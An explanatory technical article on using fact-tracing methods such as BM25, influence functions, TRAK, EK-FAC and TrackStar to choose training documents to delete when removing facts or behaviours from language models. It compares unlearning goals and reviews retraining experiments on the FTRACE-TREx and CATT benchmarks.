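# Using fact tracing to choose what to delete: document removal and knowledge unlearning in language models

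## Facts, training documents and what it means to remove knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Nearly all its knowledge of the world comes from its training documents. Fact tracing tries to find which of these documents led the model to recall a particular fact. A tracing method ranks the documents by how much each one contributed to the recall.

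Such a ranking could also be used to remove facts. A developer whose model contains something it shouldn't, such as someone's private details or hazardous technical knowledge, could trace the fact, delete the highest-ranked documents and retrain the model. Retraining is expensive, so the developer might instead change the finished model's weights until it behaves as if it had never been trained on those documents, which is roughly what researchers mean by "unlearning". *Data-Centric AI in the Age of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach for problematic outputs in general, using attribution to identify the source and unlearning to remove its effect. It is hard to judge whether removal has worked, because people use the term to mean several different things, and a method can achieve one of them while completely failing at the others.

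### Facts and how to test for them

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of general text in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the words that actually came next more probable. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on two passes through English C4, a collection of web text of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller, specialised collection. A research group can repeat a fine-tuning run many times, but hardly anyone can repeat pretraining, even though much of a model's knowledge comes from it.

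Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" becomes (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*). To test whether a model knows a fact, they give it the subject and relation and check whether it supplies the object. Chang and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each of 97 relations and let the model complete the sentence freely, so random guessing scores close to zero. Their largest model got 32.4% right. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, instead had the model pick the object from a list of candidates.

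Whether a model appears to have forgotten a fact can depend on the format of the test. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* points out that a model trained to forget through question-and-answer pairs might fail on "When was Stephen King born?" and still get the year right in a fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice version.

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) explains that training can lower the probability of the year itself, but a multiple-choice test only requires the model to produce the letter "A", whose probability the training did not lower. There is also no natural probability threshold for knowing a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, asked whether a model that makes an assertion with 10% probability "knows" it. Saying that a model knows Curie's birthplace is shorthand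 for how it does on some set of prompts under some scoring rule.

### What fact tracing claims

Akyürek and colleagues coined the term "fact tracing" and call the training examples that taught the model a fact its "proponents". A tracing method gives every document an attribution score for a query such as "Marie Curie was born in", and the documents with the highest scores are the supposed proponents. The scores imply a prediction, which Yu and colleagues state as a counterfactual, that a model trained without those examples would no longer show the behaviour. In the Curie example, if the developer deleted the top-ranked documents and trained a new model on everything else, it would fail to produce "Warsaw", or at least would give it a lower probability. This prediction can be false, because the scores are computed without training the new model.

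A document can state a fact without having influenced the model. If the model already predicts "Warsaw" as Curie's birthplace with near certainty, training on another biography of her will barely change that prediction. Conversely, Chang and colleagues found that many of the passages that most influenced their model's answers do not state the fact, and seem to work by making a common answer or a familiar name more likely.

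### Three goals under one word

Someone who wants a model to "forget" where Curie was born may want to remove the influence of certain documents, remove the knowledge itself, or only stop the model from giving the answer.

Influence removal is the goal with a precise definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it. Write D for the whole training set and F for the forget set, the examples whose influence has to go. What remains, D without F, is the retain set R. Training involves chance, so training on R could yield any of a range of models, some more probable than others. Exact unlearning requires a procedure that starts from the model trained on D and yields the same probability distribution over models as training on R from scratch. Approximate unlearning allows a gap between the two distributions, as long as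 some chosen measure of distance stays at or below a tolerance τ. The measure can compare weights or behaviour. One popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of data protection, and requires that for every set S of possible outcomes

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. With ε and δ close to zero, no test could reliably tell the two apart. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name "unlearn set" for F but has the same target, a model that approximates the retrained one.

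Knowledge removal targets a fact without specifying which documents to remove. The model should be unable to produce the fact however anyone asks, so somebody has to decide what related information must go too. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. The difficulty is practical as well as philosophical, because people can infer a removed fact from others the model retains. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still holds that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

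Output suppression requires the least change to the model's internals. A developer can train the model to decline questions about Curie's birthplace, or leave the weights alone and put a filter between the model and the user. This is enough for many purposes. But the filter has to recognise the answer to block it, so the system as a whole still contains the fact. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make this point about filters for pictures of Spiderman.

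### How the goals come apart

Suppose a training corpus contains forty documents that give Marie Curie's birthplace, and the publisher of one of them, a biography, withdraws permission. The developer puts the biography in the forget set, retrains on the rest and asks the new model where Curie was born. It answers "Warsaw". Influence removal is complete, since the new model was trained without the biography, but knowledge removal has failed because the other thirty-nine documents contain the same fact. By the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, the model has been unlearned correctly, because it should be able to answer from the data it still has permission to use.

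Forty is a small number for a famous fact. Chang and colleagues counted the C4 passages that mention both the subject and the object of each fact, and the most frequent facts had counts of ten thousand or more. But a search for the two names returns too much, because not all such passages state the relation. Nadkarni and colleagues note that "Paris" and "France" can occur together in a document that never calls Paris the capital, and a page about a Curie museum in Warsaw might not say where Curie was born.

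It also returns too little, because the developer would have to find the fact's whole corpus footprint, meaning every passage that can support it directly or indirectly. Akyürek and colleagues note that a model could infer Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. Similarly, one passage might place Curie's birth on Freta Street and another might place Freta Street in Warsaw. Even without those passages, a model that has learned she was Polish could reasonably guess Warsaw because it is the capital.

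Models also guess this way in experiments. TOFU is an unlearning benchmark built on fictitious people, so web pages can't supply the answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that the TOFU reference model still leaked target facts at a high rate under direct questioning, although it never trained on the target examples. It had picked up biases in the remaining data that pointed to the right answers. A match with the retrained model therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone. Bogen and colleagues give a case from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excludes Disney's own artwork, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. The training set included people's personal photographs of him.

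The mismatch takes other forms too. A model that declines to name Curie's birthplace may still have the fact in its weights, and a rephrased question or a little further fine-tuning can recover it. If the user pastes a biography into the prompt, even a model that lacks the fact will produce it. Influence removal can also require a model to lose abilities that nobody wanted to remove. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on mathematical solutions without authorisation. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, an unlearned model has to get worse at mathematics to match one retrained without them. Blocking the original problems does not achieve that.

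### Why a model is not a database

An administrator can delete the record of Curie's birthplace from a database and leave the neighbouring records intact, but a trained model has no separate record to delete. Training spreads the effect of each document over weights that nobody can read as statements, and Bogen and colleagues conclude that there is no clean way to locate one piece of information in the weights and delete it. Before training, a developer can treat the training set as a database and delete discrete items from it, such as a named file or a web domain. This does not work for patterns that the model assembles from many items, none of which contains the pattern on its own.

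The developer therefore has to translate "remove this knowledge" into "remove these items", and Bogen and colleagues see no principled way of doing it. A narrow list misses some of the items that carry the knowledge. A broad list, which for Curie might include every document that mentions her or Warsaw, would probably remove the knowledge, but it would also remove information about radium, two Nobel prizes and a good deal of Polish history. Even a careful list can have side effects, since removing some facts from the training data may change how the model answers questions about seemingly unrelated ones. Fact tracing is attractive because it could base the list on evidence about the model rather than on someone's guess about which documents matter.

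### Retraining as the standard, and its price

Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the forget set the "gold standard" of unlearning, because documents that are never used in training cannot affect the weights. No method that uses less compute offers such a simple guarantee. Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks around the phrase because the guarantee covers only the documents in the forget set, not the knowledge in them or what the model may output.

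Retraining also gives the other methods a target. Without it, an evaluator who measures forgetting by counting wrong answers will give the highest score to a model that refuses every question. The retrained model may well answer some of the questions correctly, and a model that answers far fewer correctly has overshot the target.

The problem with retraining from scratch is its cost. Xu and colleagues cite a figure of more than $100 million for building GPT-4, a 2023 model, and a developer who retrains loses everything spent on the previous model. Deletion requests also arrive one at a time, sometimes with deadlines. California's privacy law, for example, gives businesses 45 days to reply, extendable to 90. A developer could save up requests and retrain once for the whole batch. Some training schemes limit how much of a model needs retraining after a deletion, but the developer must adopt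 them before training starts, so they can't be used for existing models trained in the ordinary way.

Most evidence therefore comes from substitutes for full retraining. Yoon and colleagues accept several, including repeating only the fine-tuning stage, retraining a smaller model, or using a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the forget set entered training. They ask authors to say which substitute they used and what it fails to capture. Nadkarni and colleagues go back to a checkpoint partway through pretraining, alter the relevant documents in the next stretch of data and rerun only that stretch. This takes far less computation, but the model keeps whatever it learned about Curie before the checkpoint.

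At any scale, a retraining check (retraining without the documents on the removal list, then testing for the fact) means little without controls. Two models trained on identical data can give different answers, partly because the order of the training examples is random. Suppose the original model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90 and the model retrained without the traced documents gives it 0.84. If three control runs, trained with nothing removed, give 0.82, 0.88 and 0.91, the drop is noise. A second type of control removes the same amount of text chosen at random, because any deletion leaves the model with less to learn from, and the drop might have nothing to do with Curie. Yu and colleagues averaged their retraining results over eight random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run), which was feasible only because they were working with fine-tuning data.

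A drop larger than the drop in the controls is evidence that the removed documents helped cause the recall, but not that they were the only cause. Nadkarni and colleagues state explicitly that documents can have a causal effect without being the only cause, and without their removal reducing accuracy to zero. A tracing method could pass this test on the Curie example, with a clear and repeatable drop in the probability of "Warsaw", even if the model still answers correctly every time.

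## Scoring documents for a fact and drawing up a removal list

To trace Marie Curie's birthplace, a developer first writes the fact as a query made up of a prompt, such as "Marie Curie was born in the city of:", and the answer, "Warsaw". The answer must be included because tracing explains one particular output. If the model wrongly said "Paris", the developer would trace "Paris". The tracing method then scores every candidate document against the query and ranks them by score. Text-matching scores depend only on the words in the query and the document, while gradient scores also depend on the trained model.

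### Text matching

The simplest search keeps every document that contains both the subject and the object. Chang and colleagues made their C4 counts this way, ignoring capitalization and accepting any known alias of each name. The results are not ranked, so a developer who can delete only 200 documents and gets 10,000 matches has no way to choose among them.

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s that search engines made standard, supplies an order. For a query q and a document d it adds up one term for each query word w:

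BM25(d, q) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(w, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / average length) ]

Here f(w, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document and |d| is the document's length. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain, so "Curie" counts for much more than "born". The constant k₁ sets how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b sets how strongly the formula penalises long documents. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it needs very little compute. Yu and colleagues scored 5,000 documents with it in about six seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas a job that scored the same number of documents with the gradient method EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods took 39 hours on a data-centre GPU.

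### The influence score

Gradient methods estimate how the model's answer would change if training had given one document slightly more or less weight. Most of them start from the influence function, an idea from statistics, which gives the score

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. L(q) is computed only on the answer, "Warsaw", and L(d) on every token in the document. The query gradient ∇L(q) has one number for each weight in the model, the rate at which the loss on "Warsaw" would rise if that weight increased slightly. The document gradient ∇L(d) is the same for the loss on the document. Training on a document moves the weights against its gradient, which makes the document more probable. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the score is positive and the same step also makes "Warsaw"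 more probable. A negative score means that the step makes "Warsaw" less probable.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Where the curvature is strong, a single document can hardly move the weights because the rest of the training data constrains them. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the gradient's components in those directions.

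Accounting for curvature through the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, can change the ranking. Suppose a model has only two weights, the query gradient is (2, 1), and documents A and B have gradients (1, 3) and (2, 0). The dot product with the query gradient gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 4. Now let the curvature be 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second, with no interaction between them. Dividing the second term of each dot product by 10 lowers A's score to 2.3 and leaves B's at 4, so B ranks first. Up to sign and scale, the product H⁻¹∇L(d) also estimates how training on document d changes the weights, and some unlearning methods apply that change in reverse.

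For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so every practical method has to approximate it. Even with an exact Hessian, the score would differ from the effect of a real deletion, because the formula describes a tiny change in one document's weight, starting from the finished model, while a removal list takes out hundreds of documents completely and training starts again from the beginning. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, acknowledge that influence functions are a poor match for the effect of such retraining in neural networks. They tested their scores against a more local quantity, defined near the trained weights, and left open how well that quantity captures what happens in training.

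Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that most attribution methods are additive, meaning that they estimate a group's effect by summing its members' scores. But if forty documents give Curie's birthplace, each one could deserve a score near zero, even though removing all forty might erase the fact.

### What TRAK, EK-FAC and TrackStar approximate

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, replaces the network with a simpler model. Close to the final weights it treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. Statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. TRAK also multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, compressing it from millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the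 products between gradients. If φ(q) and φ(d) are the compressed gradients and Φ is the matrix that stacks the compressed gradients of all the documents, the score from one model is

φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(d) · (1 − p),

where ΦᵀΦ stands in for the Hessian and p is the probability that the model gives to the document's correct output. The complete method averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

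*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) works out how much error each simplification adds. The leave-one-out formula adds almost none, while the linear approximation adds a lot but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compression can do more harm, because TRAK may miss the influential examples altogether if each gradient is reduced to too few numbers. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, so they are only suggestive for large language models.

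EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the full gradients and simplifies the Hessian instead. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Another pass over the data then corrects the strength of the curvature along each resulting direction. Grosse and colleagues applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights, but could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. One of their shortcuts was to filter candidates by word overlap with the query before computing gradients, so a relevant document that used different words might never be scored.

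They also left out the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and used only the layers that process each position separately. This saves computation but loses some accuracy. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared several methods on a language model with about 1.6 million weights and found that EK-FAC offered the best trade-off between accuracy and computing time. Leaving out the attention layers lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

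TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, compresses gradients as TRAK does and adds several corrections. It first divides each component of a gradient by that component's typical size, which the training algorithm already tracks, so that a few outlier weights don't dominate. After compressing the result to 65,536 numbers, it applies an approximation of the Hessian based partly on the gradients of the test questions, which reduces the influence of anything the questions share, such as the wording of the template. Finally, it scales every gradient to length one, making the score a cosine between −1 and 1. This scaling was critical because long and irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients. On C4, the top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 1.5% of facts without the scaling, 39.3% with it, and 51.5% with the template correction as well.

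Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on all 365 million passages of C4 for their largest model. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, but they only have to be computed once and can be reused for any number of queries. Testing on larger collections revealed weaknesses that small tests had missed. Their version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact) of 0.401 when each fact had only 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

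BM25 was still better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, with one in its top ten for 84.5% of facts. However, one extra training step on a passage from TrackStar's top ten raised the probability of the answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25. This test measures the effect of training a finished model on a passage again, but deleting that passage from the original training data may make no difference.

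The passages also show that a removal list might include text that doesn't state the fact. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, TrackStar's top result is a passage about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. This passage plausibly strengthens the pattern that places take their names from people, but deleting it would remove no information about Disney. Other results are irrelevant, such as the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, which advertises a podcast about comics and games.

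### Recall when many documents state a fact

One good passage in the top ten is enough to explain an answer, but a removal list must include nearly every passage that teaches the fact. In a natural corpus, nobody has a complete list of those passages to check against. Yu and colleagues therefore built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), in which every fact is fictitious, so the documents that teach it are its only possible source.

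They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, on made-up functions that each return a fixed value. A technical reference, a tutorial and an annotated test file might all explain that function f2 always returns v2. The test prompt, "The output of f2(67) is", uses a wording and an input that appear in none of these documents. The training set had 50 facts, and the number of documents per fact, N, ranged from 1 to 50. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that ranked in the top N for its query. A random ranking would score 0.02.

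| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At its published setting of 4,000 numbers per gradient, TRAK goes from finding nearly every document to missing nearly every one. Much of the drop seems to come from compressing the gradients, since the version that keeps more numbers still finds half of the documents at N = 50. This fits the theoretical warning about using too few numbers. EK-FAC declines less, and unevenly. The TrackStar figures probably understate how well the method works, because Yu and colleagues ran it without the corrections for typical gradient sizes and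 for templates.

Redundancy may not explain the whole decline. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so each document appeared 200 times in training when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were fifty.

BM25's perfect score depends on the benchmark's vocabulary. Each function has a unique name that appears in the query and in all of the function's documents, so a search for rare words will almost certainly find them. Documents about real facts may not repeat the query's words. For example, a biography might call Curie "the discoverer of polonium" instead of using her name in the sentence that gives her birthplace. In a harder version of the benchmark, Yu and colleagues added one-line distractors that copied the query's format and ended in the right value but described a different function. BM25's recall at N = 50 fell only to 0.89, while EK-FAC's fell to 0.18 and TRAK's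 to zero.

### Diluted evidence and the log-odds correction

The gradient methods failed even though the evidence was plainly in the text. To find out why, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from its tokens. A typical document had about 240 tokens, and only a few of them stated the value that the function returns. The standard score averages over all the tokens, so those few have little effect on it. Averaging also favours short texts, which helps explain why distractors of about 12 tokens harmed the results so much.

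The usual training loss makes the dilution worse. Cross-entropy, the loss in the influence score above, is −log p for a token to which the model gives probability p. The negative log-odds loss is −log[p / (1 − p)]. Differentiating with respect to p gives −1/p for cross-entropy and −1/[p(1 − p)] for the negative log-odds, so

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) · gradient of negative log-odds.

For a given token, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. Suppose a model has learned a biography of Curie so well that it predicts "Warsaw" in one sentence with probability 0.99, but gives an unusual adjective in the same sentence a probability of 0.05. The cross-entropy gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by 0.01 for "Warsaw" and by 0.95 for the adjective. So the better the model has learned a fact from a document, the less the token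 that states the fact contributes to the document's score under cross-entropy.

Yu and colleagues made two changes to correct this. They computed the document gradients from the negative log-odds, and they scored each document by the average score of its ten highest-scoring tokens. They report detailed results for one model, which was trained with distractors and fifty documents per fact, using a plain product of gradients to score the documents. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with top-token scoring alone, 0.35 with the log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

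TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but its final factor of 1 − p brings the problem back at the level of whole documents. The model had memorised the real documents and fitted the distractors poorly, so this factor was around twenty times larger for the distractors, which ranked a distractor first for every query.

The correction works less well when the evidence is less concentrated. The benchmark's second task teaches rules, such as sending a suitcase to one queue if it has a red strap and to another if it doesn't, whatever its other properties. On this task, EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.19 to 0.55, and no other gradient method exceeded 0.35. The best number of tokens to keep was also larger, and a developer working with real documents has no known correct answers to use in choosing it. On real facts from Wikipedia, removing the top-ranked documents reduced the model's recall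 of the facts more when the log-odds loss was used, for every method tested, while keeping only the top tokens made little difference.

### From a ranking to a removal list

A ranking covers the whole corpus, so the developer has to choose a cutoff for removal. A fixed score is hard to choose because, although a document without influence should score about zero, the scores have no common unit. TrackStar scales its scores to lie between −1 and 1, while scores without this scaling grow with the size of the gradients and can vary widely between queries. Park and colleagues chose TRAK's threshold by trying several values and keeping the one whose scores best predicted the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. This is feasible for small models, but for a pretrained model it requires the repeated training that tracing was meant to avoid.

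The alternative is to set a budget, a fixed number of documents to remove. In their experiment on Wikipedia facts, Yu and colleagues drew up lists that each covered fifty facts, choosing from about 1.56 million training examples. They took each fact's next-ranked document in turn, skipped any already on the list, and stopped at 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 documents. The largest budget equals the number of examples annotated as stating one of the fifty facts, about 230 per fact. An earlier protocol from Park and colleagues merged the top 500 documents for each fact, which produced lists of 4,800 to 18,200 documents, depending on the tracing method. When the lists differ in length, a method might look more effective simply because it removed more documents.

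Removing the same number of documents for every fact allows a fair comparison between methods, but a developer removing real facts should probably vary the number by fact. The number of C4 passages that mention both the subject and the object of a fact ranges from zero to about a million. If the developer removed 230 documents for each fact, most of them would be irrelevant for a fact with ten such passages, while a fact with ten thousand would keep nearly all of its passages. The passage count is a crude measure, but it gives a first estimate of how many documents to remove.

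The results also depend on how the question is phrased. Chang and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with "was born in the city of:", "was born in" and "The birthplace of ... is", along with similar variants for the other relations. TrackStar's top ten included a correct sentence for 49.6%, 46.0% and 42.4% of facts, respectively. Since a model can fail one version of a question and pass another, a developer who wants the fact gone under any wording can trace several phrasings and remove every document that appears on any of the lists. The combined list will contain more irrelevant documents than any single list. Taking only the documents that rank highly for every phrasing would give a shorter and safer list, but could miss a passage that supports just one of them.

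A developer who wants to remove both the statements of a fact and the other text that supports it has a reason to merge lists from different methods, such as BM25 and EK-FAC. At the budget of 11,522, BM25's list contained 76% of the annotated examples and EK-FAC's list with the log-odds loss contained 27%, but removing the EK-FAC list reduced recall more after retraining.

A missed document can leave the fact intact. In CATT, models trained on only one document for each function still answered 88.5% of the test prompts correctly on average. They had seen that document 200 times, far more often than a typical web page appears in pretraining, so this is close to a worst case. Even so, a list covering 49 of 50 documents might achieve very little if the remaining one is repeated often enough.

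Removing a document by mistake also removes other knowledge from the model. When Yu and colleagues retrained without the documents on their log-odds lists, accuracy on other facts with the same relations fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. How to weigh this loss against the risk of missing a relevant document depends on the fact. A good deal of loss would be acceptable when removing instructions for a weapon, but not when correcting an outdated job title. Testing the retrained model on Curie's birthplace will reveal that a list was too short, but the damage from a list that was too long shows up only if someone also tests other facts.

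## Removing traced documents from fine-tuning data and retraining

Testing a removal list takes the least compute on fine-tuning data, because the pretraining doesn't have to be repeated. A research group fine-tunes a pretrained model on a collection of documents and identifies facts that the model gets right only after fine-tuning. It traces those facts, deletes the top-ranked documents, and fine-tunes the original pretrained model again on the rest. If the new model misses more of the facts than a control run does, at least some of the deleted documents helped the model learn them. The group can retrain dozens of times with different lists and seeds.

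### The FTRACE-TREx benchmark

The standard benchmark for facts is FTRACE-TREx, which Akyürek and colleagues built from summaries of Wikipedia articles. It uses annotations from TREx, an older dataset that marks the facts each sentence states. Every sentence yields several fill-in-the-blank exercises. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" yields one exercise that blanks out "Marie Curie" and another that blanks out "Warsaw". The benchmark has about 1.56 million training exercises and 31,479 test questions. Each test question is a template sentence about a single fact, and the training exercises that state that fact are its proponents. A test question has 83 proponents on average.

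The benchmark uses only "novel facts", which the model gets wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The reasoning is that the model must have learned a novel fact from its proponents, so a good tracing method should rank them first.

Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this reasoning. Their model, Google's mT5, had already been pretrained on all of Wikipedia. It might have ranked the right answer just outside the top three guesses that the benchmark checks, so that fine-tuning only had to raise it slightly. They call this problem saturation. To avoid it, they made a second benchmark out of invented entities, and also varied the wording so that matching words would help less. On real facts, BM25, the search-engine formula, ranked the proponents better than TracIn, which compares gradients at several points in training (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78 against 0.62 at best).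 On invented facts, TracIn did better, with 1.00 against 0.88.

### Why the best search results make a weak removal list

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on FTRACE-TREx with a smaller mT5 (300 million parameters), and it also scored lower than BM25 (0.42 versus 0.77). They then ran the removal test on fifty novel facts, using three lists of training examples to remove: those ranked highest by TRAK (17,914), those ranked highest by BM25 (18,146), and all 10,780 annotated proponents of the facts.

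Removing the documents TRAK selected lowered accuracy on the fifty facts by 34 percentage points, while removing those BM25 selected lowered it by 10. Removing the annotated proponents, which were all the annotated statements of the facts in the fine-tuning data, lowered it by 12, so the models still got 88% of the facts right.

These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. A method scores well on the ranking test if it finds text that states the fact, and on the removal test if it finds text the model relied on to produce the fact. Park and colleagues suggest several reasons why these texts might differ. The annotations contain errors, though probably not enough to explain such a large gap. A model can also infer a fact from other facts, or learn a pattern from sentences about something else. For example, it might use "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" to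 learn what to call a person from Korea.

Saturation is at least as plausible as any of these explanations. If mT5 had partly learned the fifty facts in pretraining, fine-tuning only had to train it to fill in blanks of that kind, and thousands of examples about other people and places could do that without the proponents.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Park and colleagues selected fifty facts because the original model got them right, so they measured each drop from 100%. Some of those right answers were presumably luck. Without a control run, the few facts that any retrained model would miss count as damage from the removal.

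### The repetition with controls

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the missing control. They fine-tuned the same small mT5, which raised its accuracy on all test questions from 10.7% to 33.7%. They drew fifty of the 8,437 novel facts, using only those the model already answered correctly halfway through training, to exclude facts it got right by chance late in training. They then retrained with eight new seeds for each gradient-based list and with the same eight seeds on the full data.

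With nothing removed, the control models got between 80% and 92% of the fifty facts right, 86% on average. This 14-point shortfall is larger than the drop that Park and colleagues attributed to removing either BM25's list or the annotated proponents, so those two effects may have been close to zero.

The lists were also equal in length this time. The table gives the drop below the control in percentage points. "Log-odds" marks the corrected loss, which keeps a method from giving less weight to the words the model has learned best.

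| List | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Other facts, same relations (11,522 removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated proponents | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 | 25 | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 | 28 | 44 | 15.3 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten tokens | 20 | 32 | 46 | 13.9 |

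At the largest budget, the corrected loss raises TRAK's effect from 8 points to 40. It also accounts for most of EK-FAC's rise from 30 points to 46, and scoring only the top ten tokens adds the last two points.

Yu and colleagues say their results agree with the earlier finding that TRAK's choices matter more than BM25's. That is true of TRAK with the corrected loss, but TRAK as published did no better than BM25 at the largest budget, and its 8-point drop is far below the original 34. Measuring from 100% instead of from the control would raise the drop to about 22 points. The rest of the gap may come from the shorter list, or from computing the scores with one model where Park and colleagues averaged over ten. The more general claim, that the annotated statements are a poor guide to what the model needs, does hold up. Removing all of them caused a drop of 9 ± 3 points, though this figure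 is based on only three seeds.

The last column gives the drop on 5,797 other novel facts that share a relation, such as place of birth, with one of the fifty. For EK-FAC and TRAK with the corrected loss, this drop is about a third as large as the drop on the fifty facts, so some of the removed exercises evidently taught the model how to answer questions of that type. Scores on novel facts with unrelated relations changed by at most 4 points, so losing 0.7% of the training data did little harm by itself. Removing BM25's list caused a smaller drop on the fifty facts but was more selective, with a drop on related facts only a sixth as large as the drop on the fifty.

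Models retrained without the documents on the best list still got about 40% of the facts right, or about 20 of the 50, down 46 points from the control's 86%. Before fine-tuning, the model had got none of them right.

Removing more documents might work better, since the drops were still growing at the largest budget, but it would probably also do more damage to related facts. Another option is to add the full set of annotated proponents to EK-FAC's list. That list left most of them in the training data, and some of the surviving knowledge may have come from them. The experiment did not test this combination, so it does not show how much did.

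### Removing behaviours

Developers also want to remove habits from models, but the results are worse. In a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe an attempt to filter seven behaviours out of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. The behaviours included bolding text, giving both sides of every question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

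They started from OLMo's mid-training checkpoint, which comes after pretraining and an extra stage rich in maths, code and reasoning, but before the fine-tuning that makes the model an assistant. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the official set, then ranked the examples for each behaviour with EK-FAC and three other kinds of method. The first was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations. The second compared how fine-tuning had shifted those activations on each example and on questions that bring out the behaviour. The third was a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which read each example and scored it. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

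Filtering rarely beat random removal. Few training examples could have directly taught the model to say "your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of them, at most fifty, contain "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern". Removing the top 10%, or 2,500 examples, could have eliminated all of these, yet it did not reduce the model's use of the phrase. One apparent success, using the probe to filter out references to ethical frameworks, was a failed run. The retrained model scored like the unfinished checkpoint on every other behaviour as well.

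Refusal was the exception, because filtering did reduce it. Rosser and Lee then tested the effect of adding refusal examples. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems refused no more often than the checkpoint had, but adding the top-ranked refusal examples to its training data brought the refusals back.

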